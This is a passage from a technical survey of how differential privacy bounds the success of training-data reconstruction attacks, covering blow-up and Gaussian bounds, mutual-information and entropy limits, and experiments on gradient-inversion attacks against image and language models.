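As α grows, the exponent approaches 1 and the pure-DP formula returns. A procedure with a zCDP budget ρ satisfies Rényi DP with ε = αρ at every order, so one can choose the α that gives the smallest γ. The best choice is α = √(ln(1/κ)/ρ), and the result is

γ = exp(−(√ln(1/κ) − √ρ)²)

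for ρ below ln(1/κ). For the number plate this bound runs out at ρ = 9.2.

### Bounding the procedure itself

A budget is a summary of how a procedure behaves, and every bound computed from the summary must allow for the worst procedure that fits it. Hayes and colleagues skipped the summary. Let ν be the distribution of the release without the target and μ its distribution with the target. Their blow-up function is

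B_κ(μ, ν) = the maximum of P_μ[E] over all events E with P_ν[E] ≤ κ.

B is the largest probability that an event can have with the target in the training data if its probability without the target is at most κ. The proof follows the pure-DP argument, with B in place of multiplication by e^ε. The chance of guessing the target from an unrelated release may vary between targets, but it averages at most κ. Because B is concave in κ, the average of its values is at most its value at the average. If one pair (μ, ν) is the worst case for every target and every set of known examples, then γ = B_κ(μ, ν).

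The same quantity appears when membership inference is treated as a statistical test. The trade-off function f gives the lowest possible rate of missed targets for each rate a of false alarms, and

B_κ(μ, ν) = 1 − f(κ).

The limit on reconstruction is therefore the detection rate of the best membership test with a false-alarm rate of κ. To pick the right plate from 10,000, an attacker needs evidence strong enough for a test with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000. *Bounding data reconstruction attacks with the hypothesis testing interpretation of differential privacy* (2023) used this link to bound γ directly, whereas Hayes and colleagues had estimated it by simulation.

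For DP-SGD with full batches, the bound has a closed form. Every step uses every example, and the attacker subtracts the gradients of the examples they know. In units of the clipping norm, this leaves the target's gradient, whose length is at most 1, plus noise with standard deviation σ in every entry. In the worst case, the gradient's length is exactly 1 at each of the T steps. Rotating the coordinates puts the target's whole contribution on one axis, so the attacker has T useful numbers, each with mean 1 if the target was present and 0 if not.

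The sum of these numbers has mean T or 0 and standard deviation σ√T. Dividing by σ√T gives a score with standard deviation 1 and mean √T/σ or 0. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test declares the target present when the score exceeds some threshold t. Write Φ(x) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. A false-alarm rate of κ requires 1 − Φ(t) = κ, so t = −Φ⁻¹(κ). With the target present, the score exceeds t with probability Φ(√T/σ − t), and therefore

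γ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + √T/σ).

For the plate, Φ⁻¹(1/10,000) is −3.72. With √T/σ = 1, the sum is −2.72 and γ is 0.33%, or 33 times the prior chance. The table compares three bounds for this example, using ρ = T/(2σ²) and the conversion from ρ to ε at δ = 0.00001. "None" marks a bound of 100% or more.

| √T/σ | ρ | ε | Bound from ε and δ | Bound from ρ | Gaussian formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 2.5 | 0.13% | 0.08% | 0.06% |
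| 1 | 0.5 | 5.3 | 2.0% | 0.44% | 0.33% |
| 2 | 2 | 11.6 | none | 7.2% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 4.5 | 18.9 | none | 43% | 24% |
| 5 | 12.5 | 36.5 | none | none | 90% |
| 10 | 50 | 98 | none | none | above 99.99% |

Part of the loss in the fourth column comes from the conversion. In the second row, using the exact ε at that δ, 4.38, lowers the bound from 2.0% to 0.8%. The rest comes from the choice of δ. Each valid pair (ε, δ) gives a straight line, κ·e^ε + δ, that lies above the blow-up curve and at best touches it at one value of κ. The same noise also satisfies DP with ε = 3.22 and δ = 0.00077, and this pair gives a bound of exactly 0.33%. That δ would look too large in a privacy policy, but it gives the tightest bound for a secret with 10,000 possible values.

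### The same noise and a harder target

In the earlier example of a single gradient clipped to norm 1 and released with noise of variance 0.01, √T/σ is 10. For the plate, the formula then allows an attack that fails only about twice in ten billion attempts, so it gives no useful guarantee.

If the secret is a random number of one hundred digits, κ is 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and Φ⁻¹(κ) is about −21.3. Adding 10 gives −11.3, so γ is about 10⁻²⁹. The release may have multiplied the attacker's chances by 10⁷¹, but exact recovery is still practically impossible. The formula based on ρ gives 3 × 10⁻²⁹, so for very small κ the choice between these two bounds hardly matters. The bound from ε and δ is much weaker, because it can never fall below δ, which is 10⁻⁵ here.

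A tiny κ is hard to justify. For a handwritten digit from MNIST, Hayes and colleagues calculate a κ of about 10⁻⁴⁷² when a reconstruction must get every pixel within 32/255 of its true value. Their calculation assumes an attacker who considers every pattern of pixels equally likely. For an attacker who has narrowed the image down to 10,000 candidates, κ is the same as for the plate, so noise of variance 0.01 guarantees nothing.

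### Random batches

When each example joins a batch with probability q, the release with the target follows a mixture of Gaussians, one for every possible pattern of participation, so the simple formula no longer applies. Hayes and colleagues estimate the bound by drawing many samples from ν, keeping the fraction κ with the highest ratios of μ to ν, and dividing the sum of those ratios by the total number of samples. Direct sampling works for κ = 1/10,000 but cannot work for κ = 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

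Their calculations also show that ε alone does not determine the risk of reconstruction. They fixed ε at 4, δ at 0.00001 and the number of steps at 100, and adjusted the noise for each sampling rate q. For a target drawn from ten candidates, the bound was about 20% at q = 0.01 and about 35% at q = 0.99, and their attacks also succeeded more often at the higher rate. With ε = 32 and a hundred candidates, the bound was 40% at the low sampling rate and 100% at the high one. A report that gives only ε and δ therefore omits information needed to assess the risk of reconstruction.

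### Bounds on squared error

A success probability counts a guess just outside the threshold as a complete failure. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning* (Guo, Karrer and colleagues, 2022) instead treats reconstruction as statistical estimation and bounds the mean squared error (MSE) from below. It proves two bounds, one from Rényi DP and one from Fisher information.

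The bound from Rényi DP uses the Hammersley–Chapman–Robbins inequality. Suppose an attacker's estimate of a pixel is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over the noise. If the pixel changes by an amount h, the average estimate must also change by h. When the two releases have similar distributions, the average can only move this far if the estimate varies a great deal. For order α = 2 the inequality gives a variance of at least h²/(e^ε − 1). A pixel between 0 and 1 can always move by at least 1/2 in one direction, so

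MSE ≥ 1/(4(e^ε − 1)).

The bound can be informative even at privacy budgets that give little protection against membership inference. For a person's age on a scale from 0 to 100 and ε = 2, the bound on the variance is 391, which corresponds to a standard deviation of almost 20 years.

At large ε, the exponential makes the bound very loose. Suppose someone releases a single number between 0 and 1 with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1. Using the release itself as the obvious unbiased estimate gives an MSE of 0.01. The order-2 budget is ε = 100, and the formula guarantees an MSE of only about 10⁻⁴⁴. The formula compares two values half the range apart, which are easy to distinguish despite the noise, while the attacker's difficulty is in distinguishing values that differ by about 0.1.

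Fisher information addresses that difficulty because it measures how strongly the distribution of the release responds to a very small change in the data. For noise of standard deviation s on a gradient, the information matrix is JᵀJ/s², where J contains the derivatives of the gradient with respect to the pixels. By the Cramér–Rao inequality, an unbiased attacker's MSE over d pixels is at least d divided by the trace of this matrix. For the single noisy number, the information is 1/0.1² = 100, and the bound of 0.01 is exact.

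Because J depends on the example, the better bound is an estimate of leakage for one image, not a guarantee for all data. Guo, Karrer and colleagues note that its value should therefore stay secret. Computing the bound also requires derivatives of gradients, so they replaced ReLU and ordinary clipping with smooth versions.

The assumption that the attacker is unbiased matters more. In their test on a classifier for the digits 0 and 1, the order-2 ε was 2.49, the Rényi bound was about 0.02, and the Fisher bound exceeded 1 for every image. Yet an attacker who always answers with a uniform mid-grey picture has an MSE of at most 0.25. The theorem still holds, because a constant answer is biased, but attackers with an image prior are biased in the same way. In a separate test with very little noise, Balle and colleagues' attack produced some reconstructions with lower error than the Fisher bound,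 and Guo, Karrer and colleagues suggest that bias explains this. Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, make the same objection to usable bounds of this family and use the entropy of the data to bound the expected error of every attacker, biased or not.

### Bounds from mutual information

For a secret with a limited number of values, Guo, Sablayrolles and Sanjabi (2022), in *Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, used Fano's inequality from information theory. It relates the error rate of any guess to the mutual information I, the average amount of information that the release carries about the secret. For N equally likely values, a simplified form is

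P[correct guess] ≤ (I + ln 2)/ln N.

Rényi DP of order 1 with budget ε caps I at ε. For the plate at √T/σ = 1, I is at most 0.5 and the simplified form gives 13%. Solving the full inequality numerically, as Guo, Sablayrolles and Sanjabi do, gives 8.6%, while the Gaussian formula gives 0.33%. The gap arises because I is an average, so a bound based on I must also cover procedures that behave differently from Gaussian noise. For example, a procedure that revealed the plate outright 5% of the time and nothing otherwise would have an I of only 0.46.

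They conclude that a tolerable ε grows with ln N. For a ten-digit number, they equate an ε of about 23 with an ε of 1 for membership. But 23 is ln(10¹⁰), the number's entire information content, and at that ε Fano's inequality allows the attacker to succeed every time. At half that value, it limits success to about 53%. The scaling is sound, but 23 should not serve as a target because protection ends there.

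The method works better when one can calculate I for the actual procedure. In a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin, the secret was a patient's variant of one gene, and always guessing the most common variant was right 36.7% of the time. At a noise level with ε of about 2, the Fano bound limited success to roughly 43%, while the κ·e^ε bound ruled out nothing.

Hayes and colleagues compared the Fano and blow-up bounds for one full-batch step with a noise multiplier of 1 and a hundred candidates. They bounded the attacker's advantage, which is the gain over κ as a share of the largest possible gain. The Fano bound was 0.346, or 0.210 with a simulated estimate of I, and the blow-up bound was 0.077. The closed formula for the blow-up bound gives 0.083, so their simulated value is slightly too low and therefore not a valid guarantee.

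### One bound for several risks

Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, removed the need for simulation and widened the result. They work with f-DP, a form of DP that uses a whole trade-off function f as its guarantee instead of one ε and δ. For any procedure that satisfies f-DP, they proved that

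success ≤ 1 − f(baseline),

where the baseline is the attacker's best chance without the release. The inequality covers reconstruction, the inference of a single attribute, and singling out, in which the attacker finds a description that fits the target and nobody else in the data. For reconstruction from DP-SGD it agrees with the blow-up bound, and standard accounting software can compute f for random batches as well.

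They also give a version for when the baseline κ is unknown, which takes the largest gap between success and baseline over all possible baselines. For full-batch DP-SGD this gap is 2Φ(√T/(2σ)) − 1, which is 38 percentage points at √T/σ = 1. The worst case is an attacker who could already guess correctly 31% of the time and now succeeds 69% of the time. For the plate, the gain at the same noise level is only about a third of a percentage point, so knowing κ can make the bound much tighter.

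Kulynych and colleagues report that their bound allows about 20% less noise than the earlier Rényi-DP method for the same calculated risk. When they fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 to classify sentence sentiment, with the attacker's worst-case gain limited to 15 percentage points, accuracy rose from 52% to 70% solely because the better calculation permitted less noise. They also analysed the state-level data from the 2020 US Census, released with ε = 10.6 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. For the same noise in the published data, a standard calculation from ε puts the maximum rise in an attacker's success at more than 99 percentage points, the Rényi method at 73, and theirs at 52. Across the levels of the Census release, their figure was up to 33% below the Rényi method's.

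### What the theorems assume

All the bounds on success probability require a procedure that satisfies its stated guarantee, and they apply to the same unit of data as that guarantee. If the guarantee covers one photograph, γ applies to a plate that appears in only one photograph. A participant who contributes twenty pictures of the same car needs a guarantee that covers all twenty together.

The prior must describe what the attacker knows after seeing all the other examples. If another photograph in the training data shows the same car, an informed adversary may already know the plate, and κ is close to 1 before any release. Balle and colleagues suggest that κ need not be set too cautiously, since real attackers rarely know the rest of the dataset, but they leave the question of how much caution can safely be dropped to future work. Kulynych and colleagues warn of the opposite mistake, where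 an organisation makes its release look safer than it is by picking an unrealistically low baseline. Their warning matters more for photographs, because nobody knows the true κ and image generators keep improving the attacker's guesses.

Pathiraja and Reiter (2026), in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy*, give a method for choosing ε without committing to one prior. An organisation states the largest increase in an attacker's odds that it would tolerate at each level of prior knowledge, then uses the smallest ε that any of these limits requires. The method applies to pure DP, so it does not carry over directly to DP-SGD.

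The probability γ is an average over both the possible targets and the noise. It has to be averaged over targets because an attacker who always guesses the number plate 1234 is certain to be right about the car with that plate. Under pure DP, no single release can multiply the attacker's odds by more than a fixed factor, but with Gaussian noise a rare draw can reveal much more than usual.

### Why heuristic defences usually have no equivalent

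These theorems divide the problem into two parts: the trade-off function, which depends only on the procedure and holds for all data, and κ, which depends only on the attacker's knowledge and the definition of success. A typical heuristic defence does not allow this division, because what a pruned or distorted gradient reveals depends on the image, the current model and the attacker's knowledge together. Its designer can then only test one attack after another, an approach that *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (2024) describes as "endless and ad hoc".

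Some guarantees hold without DP. If a defence is a fixed function with N possible outputs, an attacker can make at most N different guesses, so γ is at most N·κ. This bound covers gradient compression, but it is too weak to be useful for gradients of ordinary size. Keeping only the signs of 10 million entries sends 10 million bits, so N is 2 to the power of 10 million, while a CIFAR-10 image takes only 24,576 bits to store. Keeping the largest 1% of the entries at 32 bits each still sends more than 3 million bits.

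A guarantee against attackers with every kind of prior knowledge has to be a form of DP. Balle and colleagues proved this using attackers who have narrowed the target down to two candidates and consider one of them e^ε times as likely as the other. Such an attacker's best guess is the likelier candidate unless the release favours the other by a factor of more than e^ε. If no release ever makes the other candidate the better guess, for any pair of candidates and any known dataset, then no likelihood ratio exceeds e^ε, which is the definition of ε-DP. A bound for a heuristic defence could therefore be proved only against attackers with limited knowledge, which the designer would have to specify.

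A privacy definition can use DP's terms without guaranteeing protection against reconstruction. *Reconstruction Attacks on Aggressive Relaxations of Differential Privacy* (2022) examines definitions that keep a parameter named ε but weaken DP's requirement. Its attacks reconstruct data at arbitrarily small values of that ε by detecting whether an answer contains any noise.

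## The budget at which reconstruction starts to work

The theorems show where reconstruction is impossible, but attacks may still fail beyond that range because a real attacker may do much worse than the proved limit allows. Finding the budget at which attacks start to succeed requires testing them on privately trained models or proving that some attack works. Published results put it anywhere from an ε of about 10 to more than 10,000, mostly because they differ in how much the attacker still has to find out. An attacker needs a few bits of information to pick a photograph from ten candidates, but thousands of bits to recover thousands of unknown pixel values.

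### Seeing every step or only the finished model

In 2023, Hayes and colleagues compared two attacks on image classifiers trained with DP-SGD. Both attackers were informed adversaries who also knew the training settings and the initial model. The first attacker saw only the finished model and used Balle and colleagues' method. It trained 40,000 models, each on the known examples plus a different stand-in for the target, and then trained another network to reconstruct the stand-in from a model's parameters.

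The second attacker saw the noisy gradient from every step. They subtracted the clipped gradients of the known examples, which left a remainder r_t at each step t, containing the target's clipped gradient and the noise. They then searched for an image z whose own clipped gradients g_t(z) fitted the remainders at all steps together, by minimising

Σ_t ( ‖g_t(z) − r_t‖₁ − ⟨g_t(z), r_t⟩ ).

The first term is the sum of absolute differences, and the second gets smaller as the gradients' directions get closer. Hayes and colleagues chose this loss after trying those suggested in earlier gradient-inversion papers. They gave the attacker the label and ran a million search steps with five random restarts.

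The MNIST model was a small network with 7,960 parameters, trained on 1,000 digits. The CIFAR-10 model was a large network already trained on ImageNet, and only its last layer was retrained, on 500 images. Both models trained for 100 steps, and each step used the full training set.

At large ε, the error of the attack on the gradients was smaller by orders of magnitude. This attack began to work at an ε between 100 and 1,000 on MNIST and between 1,000 and 10,000 on CIFAR-10. The attack on the finished model had worked on models trained without DP, but it failed at every reasonable privacy setting.

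At δ = 0.00001, the MNIST range corresponds to a ρ of roughly 50 to 800, and the CIFAR-10 range to roughly 800 to 9,300. Each range includes the number of values the attacker had to recover, which is 784 for an MNIST digit and 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 picture. A theorem from 2026, described below, suggests that this is not a coincidence.

The attack's failure on the finished model is weaker evidence of protection than it looks. In *The Last Iterate Advantage*, Steinke, Nasr and colleagues (2024) studied how much less an attacker learns when the intermediate steps stay hidden. They estimated the leakage by treating the loss as linear, so that an example's gradient never changes during training and the final model is the starting point plus the sum of all the noisy gradients. With random batches, this sum mixes steps that used the target example with steps that did not, so the attacker loses information.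 When they fine-tuned the language model Gemma 2 with batches of 512, the standard accounting gave an ε of 26 and the linear estimate gave 6.0, while their audit could demonstrate only 2.0. The linear estimate is not a guarantee, because the true leakage exceeds it in some artificial examples they built.

With full batches, however, hiding the steps does not improve the worst-case guarantee. Every step contains the target, so for a linear loss the attacker learns as much about it from the sum as from the separate steps. Hayes and colleagues used full batches, so the formal guarantee was the same for both of their attackers, and a stronger attack on the finished model might have done much better. In federated learning, a server that receives readable updates sees the individual steps anyway.

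### Picking the target from a list

The search attack used no knowledge of what digits or photographs look like, beyond the permitted range of pixel values. Hayes and colleagues therefore built a second attack on the gradients, for an attacker who has already narrowed the target down to a list of equally likely candidates. This prior-aware attack needs no search. For each candidate z it computes the score

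S(z) = Σ_t ⟨g_t(z), r_t⟩

and picks the candidate with the highest score.

Each candidate's score is the sum of its inner-product membership test results over all T steps. If clipping shortens every candidate's gradient to length C, the target's score is on average √T/σ standard deviations above that of a candidate whose gradient is orthogonal to the target's.

With √T/σ = 1 and ten candidates at right angles to one another, the target has the highest score 34% of the time. The Gaussian formula for reconstruction robustness, with a prior success probability of 10%, gives an upper limit of 39%. The candidate with the highest score is always the most likely one, so no attack on this list can succeed more than 34% of the time, and the upper limit is five percentage points higher than it needs to be.

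On CIFAR-10, the attack's measured success was very close to the bound at all three budgets that Hayes and colleagues tried. The table lists their models' test accuracies next to the limits that the Gaussian formula implies for an attacker with ten candidates.

| ε | Test accuracy | Upper limit on picking the right candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.88% | 16% |
| 10 | 89.09% | 76% |
| 100 | 91.27% | above 99.99% |
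| No privacy | 93.91% | none |

Raising ε from 1 to 10 gained 27 points of accuracy, and raising it from 10 to 100 gained only two more. An ε of 10 already offers little protection against an attacker with a list of ten candidates, but reconstruction on the same kind of model still failed at an ε of 100 when the attacker had no list. Whether the privacy at 89% accuracy is acceptable therefore depends on whether anyone could draw up such a list. These accuracies come from training on only 500 pictures. Hayes and colleagues mention that an earlier group reached 94.2% at ε = 8 by fine-tuning the same network on far more data.

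When the candidate attack was repeated on MNIST, longer lists lowered both the bound and the measured success, and the two stayed fairly close for ε below 10 and lists of up to 1,024 images. Making the network a hundred times larger had almost no effect, nor did replacing the candidate digits with random noise, because the attack uses only the gradients' inner products.

The attack depended heavily on knowing the other training examples. When the attacker did not subtract their gradients, success fell somewhat with four other examples in the training set and fell to the level of random guessing with 128. Similar digits have similar gradients, so the unsubtracted gradients raise the scores of wrong candidates. An outsider who knows none of the other data is therefore much weaker than the attacker in the table. A defender cannot count on the attacker lacking this knowledge, because the server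 in a small federation may know most of a batch or receive an update computed on a single example.

The clipping norm also affected the result. With a norm of 0.1, every gradient reached the limit and the attack matched the bound. With a norm of 1, the average gradient length was 0.9 at ε = 1 and 0.5 at ε = 40, and the attack fell further below the bound. Hayes and colleagues conjecture that the extra protection is real, because the noise is proportional to the clipping norm and so hides an example with a shorter gradient better than the accounting assumes.

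### Equal ε with unequal risk

The bound for random batches depends on the sampling rate q as well as on ε, and so does the measured success of attacks. On MNIST, with ε fixed at 4, 100 steps and ten candidates, measured success rose from about 15% at q = 0.01 to 32% at q = 0.99, just below the bound's 20% and 35%.

This is because, at δ = 0.00001, ε depends on rare releases that give unusually strong evidence about the target, while the chance of picking one candidate out of ten depends mostly on typical releases. With q = 0.01, the target joins one step on average, and in 37% of runs it joins none, which leaves the attacker with the prior chance of 10%. When it does join a step, that step reveals a lot, because the noise is weaker than it would have to be at q = 0.99 for the same ε. A setting that gives strong evidence in a few runs and none in many others can therefore have the same ε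 as one that gives moderate evidence in every run.

Random batches also require a different attack, because summing all the inner products adds noise from the many steps that did not use the target. Hayes and colleagues therefore kept only the largest qT inner products for each candidate (20 out of 1,000 steps at q = 0.02), which raised the success rate considerably, to near the bound.

### A limit set by entropy

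The 2023 experiments left open whether reconstruction without a list starts at a predictable budget. In September 2026, Cairney-Leeming and colleagues answered with a lower limit on the error of every attack and an attack that works once the budget is well above that limit.

Let the target x consist of d numbers and be independent of the known examples. For any ρ-zCDP procedure and any attack that produces an estimate x̂,

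E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x‖² ≥ (1/(2πe)) · exp((2/d)(h − ρ)).

The left-hand side is the relative squared error, which is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for an attacker who guesses all zeros. The symbol h is the differential entropy of the target after the target is rescaled so that its average squared length is d. It measures how uncertain the attacker is before seeing the release.

The proof first shows that ρ caps information. Letting the order α in the definition of zCDP approach 1 limits the average log ratio between the probabilities of a release under two neighbouring datasets to ρ. It follows that the release carries at most ρ nats of mutual information about the target, where a nat is about 1.44 bits. The attacker computes x̂ from the release and the known examples, so x̂ cannot carry more than that. (Cairney-Leeming and colleagues let one example replace another, but comparing each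 release with a run without the target gives the same cap under the add-or-remove convention.)

The second step shows that low information means high error. Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty from h(x) to the uncertainty that remains once x̂ is known. What remains is at most the entropy of the error x − x̂. Among all errors with the same mean squared size D, Gaussian errors have the greatest entropy, which is (d/2)·ln(2πeD/d). Therefore

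ρ ≥ h(x) − (d/2)·ln(2πeD/d),

and solving for D gives the theorem.

If the target consists of d independent Gaussian values, h is (d/2)·ln(2πe) and the bound simplifies to exp(−2ρ/d). Halving the typical error in one direction takes one bit of information, so halving it in all 3,072 directions of a CIFAR-10 image takes 3,072 bits. The running example, a single gradient clipped to norm 1 and released with noise of variance 0.01, has ρ = 50 and can reveal at most 72 bits. The table gives the lowest possible relative squared error for a Gaussian target at this noise level and three others.

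| Variance per entry | ρ | 10 dimensions | 100 dimensions | 784 dimensions | 3,072 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.997 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 0.00005 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 0.001 | 500 | below 10⁻⁴⁰ | 0.00005 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 0.0001 | 5,000 | below 10⁻⁴⁰ | below 10⁻⁴⁰ | 0.000003 | 0.04 |

With ρ = 50, an attacker can remove at most 3% of the squared error in 3,072 dimensions. In 10 dimensions, the theorem does not rule out an almost exact copy at the same budget. This budget, which corresponds to an ε of 98, therefore gives strong protection to the higher-dimensional data but may not protect the lower-dimensional data at all.

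### An attack that works above the limit

A small lower bound does not prove that an attack can reach it. The second half of the result provides an attack, but only for linear regression with output perturbation. Linear regression predicts a number from an image x as the inner product x·θ, where θ is the list of parameters. Output perturbation trains the model without noise, then adds Gaussian noise once to the trained parameters. Here, the loss limits how much one badly predicted example can affect the model, and a penalty of strength λ keeps the parameters small.

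When training has converged, the gradients of all the examples and of the penalty sum to zero. An attacker who knows every example but one can therefore find the missing gradient by adding up the known terms and negating the result. In linear regression, an example's gradient is the image multiplied by a single number, its clipped prediction error. The missing gradient is therefore a multiple of the target image, which is also what makes recovery by division possible.

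The attacker has only the noisy parameters, so the known terms do not sum to exactly the right value. Each of the d parameters has noise with variance proportional to 1/ρ, so the total squared error is proportional to d/ρ. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 99%, the relative squared error is at most a constant times d/ρ. The proof requires that the number of training examples grows at least in proportion to d, that λ is not too small, and that the clipping threshold is not large compared with the noise in the labels. It also leaves the sign and scale of the image undetermined, so the attacker may recover a photographic negative, but has only two versions to check.

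Together, the lower bound on reconstruction error and the error proved for the attack place the transition near ρ = d. The transition is called sharp because of how the threshold scales with the dimension; the error does not drop suddenly at one budget. For a Gaussian target, the lower bound is 0.14 at ρ = d and about two in a billion at ρ = 10d, where the proved error of the attack is still a constant times one tenth. The error of the best attack lies somewhere between these two bounds, and the proofs do not determine where.

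Tests on photographs followed the predicted scaling. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues trained private linear models to tell elephants from pandas on 2,160 ImageNet pictures, which they shrank to various sizes between 12 and 12,288 values. Each image size gave a different curve when they plotted reconstruction error against ρ, but the curves coincided when they plotted it against ρ/d. Each point averages only six attacks, one per class for each of three random seeds, and they resolved the sign in the attacker's favour. They also chose the training settings by accuracy on private data without counting this towards ρ, which is acceptable for a test of scaling but would not be for a real release.

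The lower bound holds for every ρ-zCDP procedure, including DP-SGD. The proof that the attack succeeds does not cover DP-SGD, and Cairney-Leeming and colleagues leave private gradient descent and non-linear models to future work. They also note that the attacker must know all the other examples. If several are unknown, the condition that the gradients sum to zero generally does not determine the individual images in a linear model.

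### Effective dimension

Photographs have far fewer degrees of freedom than pixels, since neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours. Suppose all the data lie in a flat subspace with s independent directions, and the attacker knows this subspace. The entropy in d dimensions is minus infinity, so the bound above is zero. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues proved a version that measures entropy inside the subspace and replaces d with s. The attacker can also project the estimate onto the subspace, which removes the noise in all the other directions. This reduces the relative squared error from a multiple of d/ρ to a multiple of s/ρ, so the transition moves to about ρ = s.

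Real pictures do not lie exactly in any such subspace. In a test on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images of frogs and trucks, the attacker estimated the main directions of variation from the known images and kept between 10 and 1,000 of them. The error curves again lined up when plotted against ρ/s. With only ten directions, however, the error eventually stopped falling even as the budget grew, because ten directions cannot describe a whole picture. Keeping few directions gives a rough image at a small budget, and finer detail requires a larger budget.

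In the running example, ρ is 50, which is far below 3,072 but well above 10. The noise can therefore hide nearly all the detail of a picture while still allowing accurate recovery of its ten strongest components, such as overall brightness and the rough layout of light and dark.

The 2023 attacks fit the same pattern if each budget is compared with the information the attacker lacked. Picking one of ten equally likely candidates requires ln(10) = 2.3 nats, and the attack that did this became reliable at an ε of 10, which corresponds to a ρ of 2. The search attack ignored the regularities of digits and photographs, so it had to determine every pixel, and it began to work at budgets comparable with the pixel count. An attacker with a good model of photographs should need a smaller budget, so later attacks on CIFAR-10 may work below the ε of 1,000 to 10,000 that the search attack needed.

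### How much uncertainty real photographs contain

Using the entropy bound on real data requires knowing the data's entropy, which nobody knows exactly for photographs. Bourne and Allison estimate a lower limit on it from a sample of images, with 95% confidence. They rotate each image's list of values, split it into small blocks and bound the entropy of each block. They report the root-mean-square error as a fraction of the error of the best guess without the release, so 1 means that the release did not help the attacker.

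For face photographs from the CelebA dataset, the lower bound on reconstruction error at ε = 16 was 0.51 in pixels and 0.59 in LPIPS features. The classifier trained at that budget was 96.1% accurate, one percentage point below the one trained without privacy. At ε = 8, the pixel bound was between 0.68 and 0.75 on all four datasets tested. These bounds are averages over the population of images, and in tests at very low leakage, between 9% and 40% of individual targets had errors below the bound.

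Bourne and Allison also ran a version of the prior-aware attack at the noise level of the running example, a single full-batch release with a noise multiplier of 0.1. They used a deliberately simple model whose gradient is the image itself. The attacker held 44,000 faces other than the target and averaged them, weighting each by how well it explained the noisy gradient. The relative root-mean-square error was between 0.71 and 0.73, both for the single release and for a 100-step run with random batches and the same information leakage.

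Squaring this gives a relative squared error of about 0.52. This is far below the 0.97 for 3,072 independent Gaussian values because the attacker has knowledge of faces. An average of other people's faces can match a new face only to a limited extent, so an attacker with a good face generator might do better. In LPIPS features, the error fell only to between 0.91 and 0.93.

Their own lower bound is zero at this noise level because of limits in the method that have little to do with how hard reconstruction is. From n sample images, the method can certify only about log₂(n) bits of uncertainty beyond that of the artificial noise it adds for the calculation. For 44,000 images that is about 15 bits, while the release may leak up to 72. The bound also counts the whole leakage against every block of the image, as if the attacker could reuse the same bits for each one. Correcting this for a specially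 constructed release raised the bound by 0.10 to 0.33. It remains unknown whether real photographs are safe at privacy budgets between the point where such bounds reach zero and the point where known attacks produce good copies.

### Attacks that use the structure of a batch

An attacker who knows none of the other examples can still use the gradient to find a low-dimensional space to search. In the earlier batch of two inputs, dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gave (0.07, 1.17, 0.57), which is 4/3 of the first input minus 1/3 of the second. In a fully connected layer, each neuron with a non-zero bias gradient gives such a mixture. The weights differ between neurons but always sum to 1. For a batch of 32 images, all the mixtures therefore lie in a flat space of at most 31 dimensions, which contains the images themselves if enough neurons are active.

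*Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (Bouros and Liavas, November 2026) added this fact to ordinary gradient matching. In the strict form of the attack, each reconstructed image must lie in the estimated space, which reduces the unknowns for a CIFAR-10 image from 3,072 to 31. The soft form only penalises images for leaving the space, and the attack applies similar penalties to the inputs of later fully connected layers. For convolutional networks, the attacker first recovers the inputs of the first fully connected layer and then searches for images that would produce them.

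Without noise, the soft form reached an LPIPS of 0.21 on batches of 64 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 0.48 for the cosine attack of Geiping and colleagues. The attacker doesn't need to know the exact batch size. Assuming 32 images when there were 16 improved the reconstructions, because the spare slots absorbed duplicates.

The noise experiments used batches of 32, clipped each example's gradient to norm 1 and added Gaussian noise. The noise distorts the estimated space as well as the gradients, and the soft form was generally less affected by this than the strict one. On a network of three fully connected layers, Bouros and Liavas still recovered recognisable versions of some CIFAR-10 images at a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB, where the noise is as strong as the gradient. On the convolutional network VGG-16, they did so down to −15 dB, where the noise has about 32 times the gradient's power.

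The noise multipliers were only 0.0046 and 0.0026, although those signal-to-noise ratios sound severe. For a single release, these multipliers correspond to a ρ of about 24,000 and 76,000, or an ε of about 25,000 and 78,000 at δ = 0.00001. Bouros and Liavas acknowledge that their noise levels may give weak formal guarantees. They no longer reported meaningful reconstructions at the next noise level they tried, where ρ was about 7,500 for the first network and 24,000 for VGG-16.

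For the CIFAR-10 network, this places the change at between two and eight times the number of values in a picture (3,072), the same order of magnitude as the threshold for linear regression. The experiment does not test that threshold, because the attacker had to separate 32 unknown images and Bouros and Liavas judged success partly by eye. They also used models trained without DP, added the noise only when collecting the gradients, and attacked five batches at each level.

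There is less evidence for text. *SOMP* (2026) describes a related attack on language-model gradients and includes an exploratory test on GPT-2 with single film reviews. Reconstruction quality fell quickly as the noise grew, but the test included no privacy accounting, so it does not link this decline to any ε.

The noise multiplier of 0.1 in the running example is more than twenty times the largest at which Bouros and Liavas recovered recognisable images. At this noise level, an attacker who relied only on the structure of the batch would probably recover nothing. An informed adversary with ten candidate photographs would almost always pick the right one, provided that the candidates' gradients had been clipped to the maximum allowed norm and pointed in clearly different directions.

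## What the guarantee does not cover

Differential privacy limits how much the results of training can differ with and without a particular record. An attacker may still learn a person's secrets from other people's records, which are present in both cases. The guarantee also does not protect against someone who sees an update before noise is added.

### Facts that other people's data reveal

*Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (Kazan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of smoking and lung cancer. If the link is not yet known, a study that finds it raises an attacker's estimate of lung cancer risk for every smoker, including those who took no part in the study.

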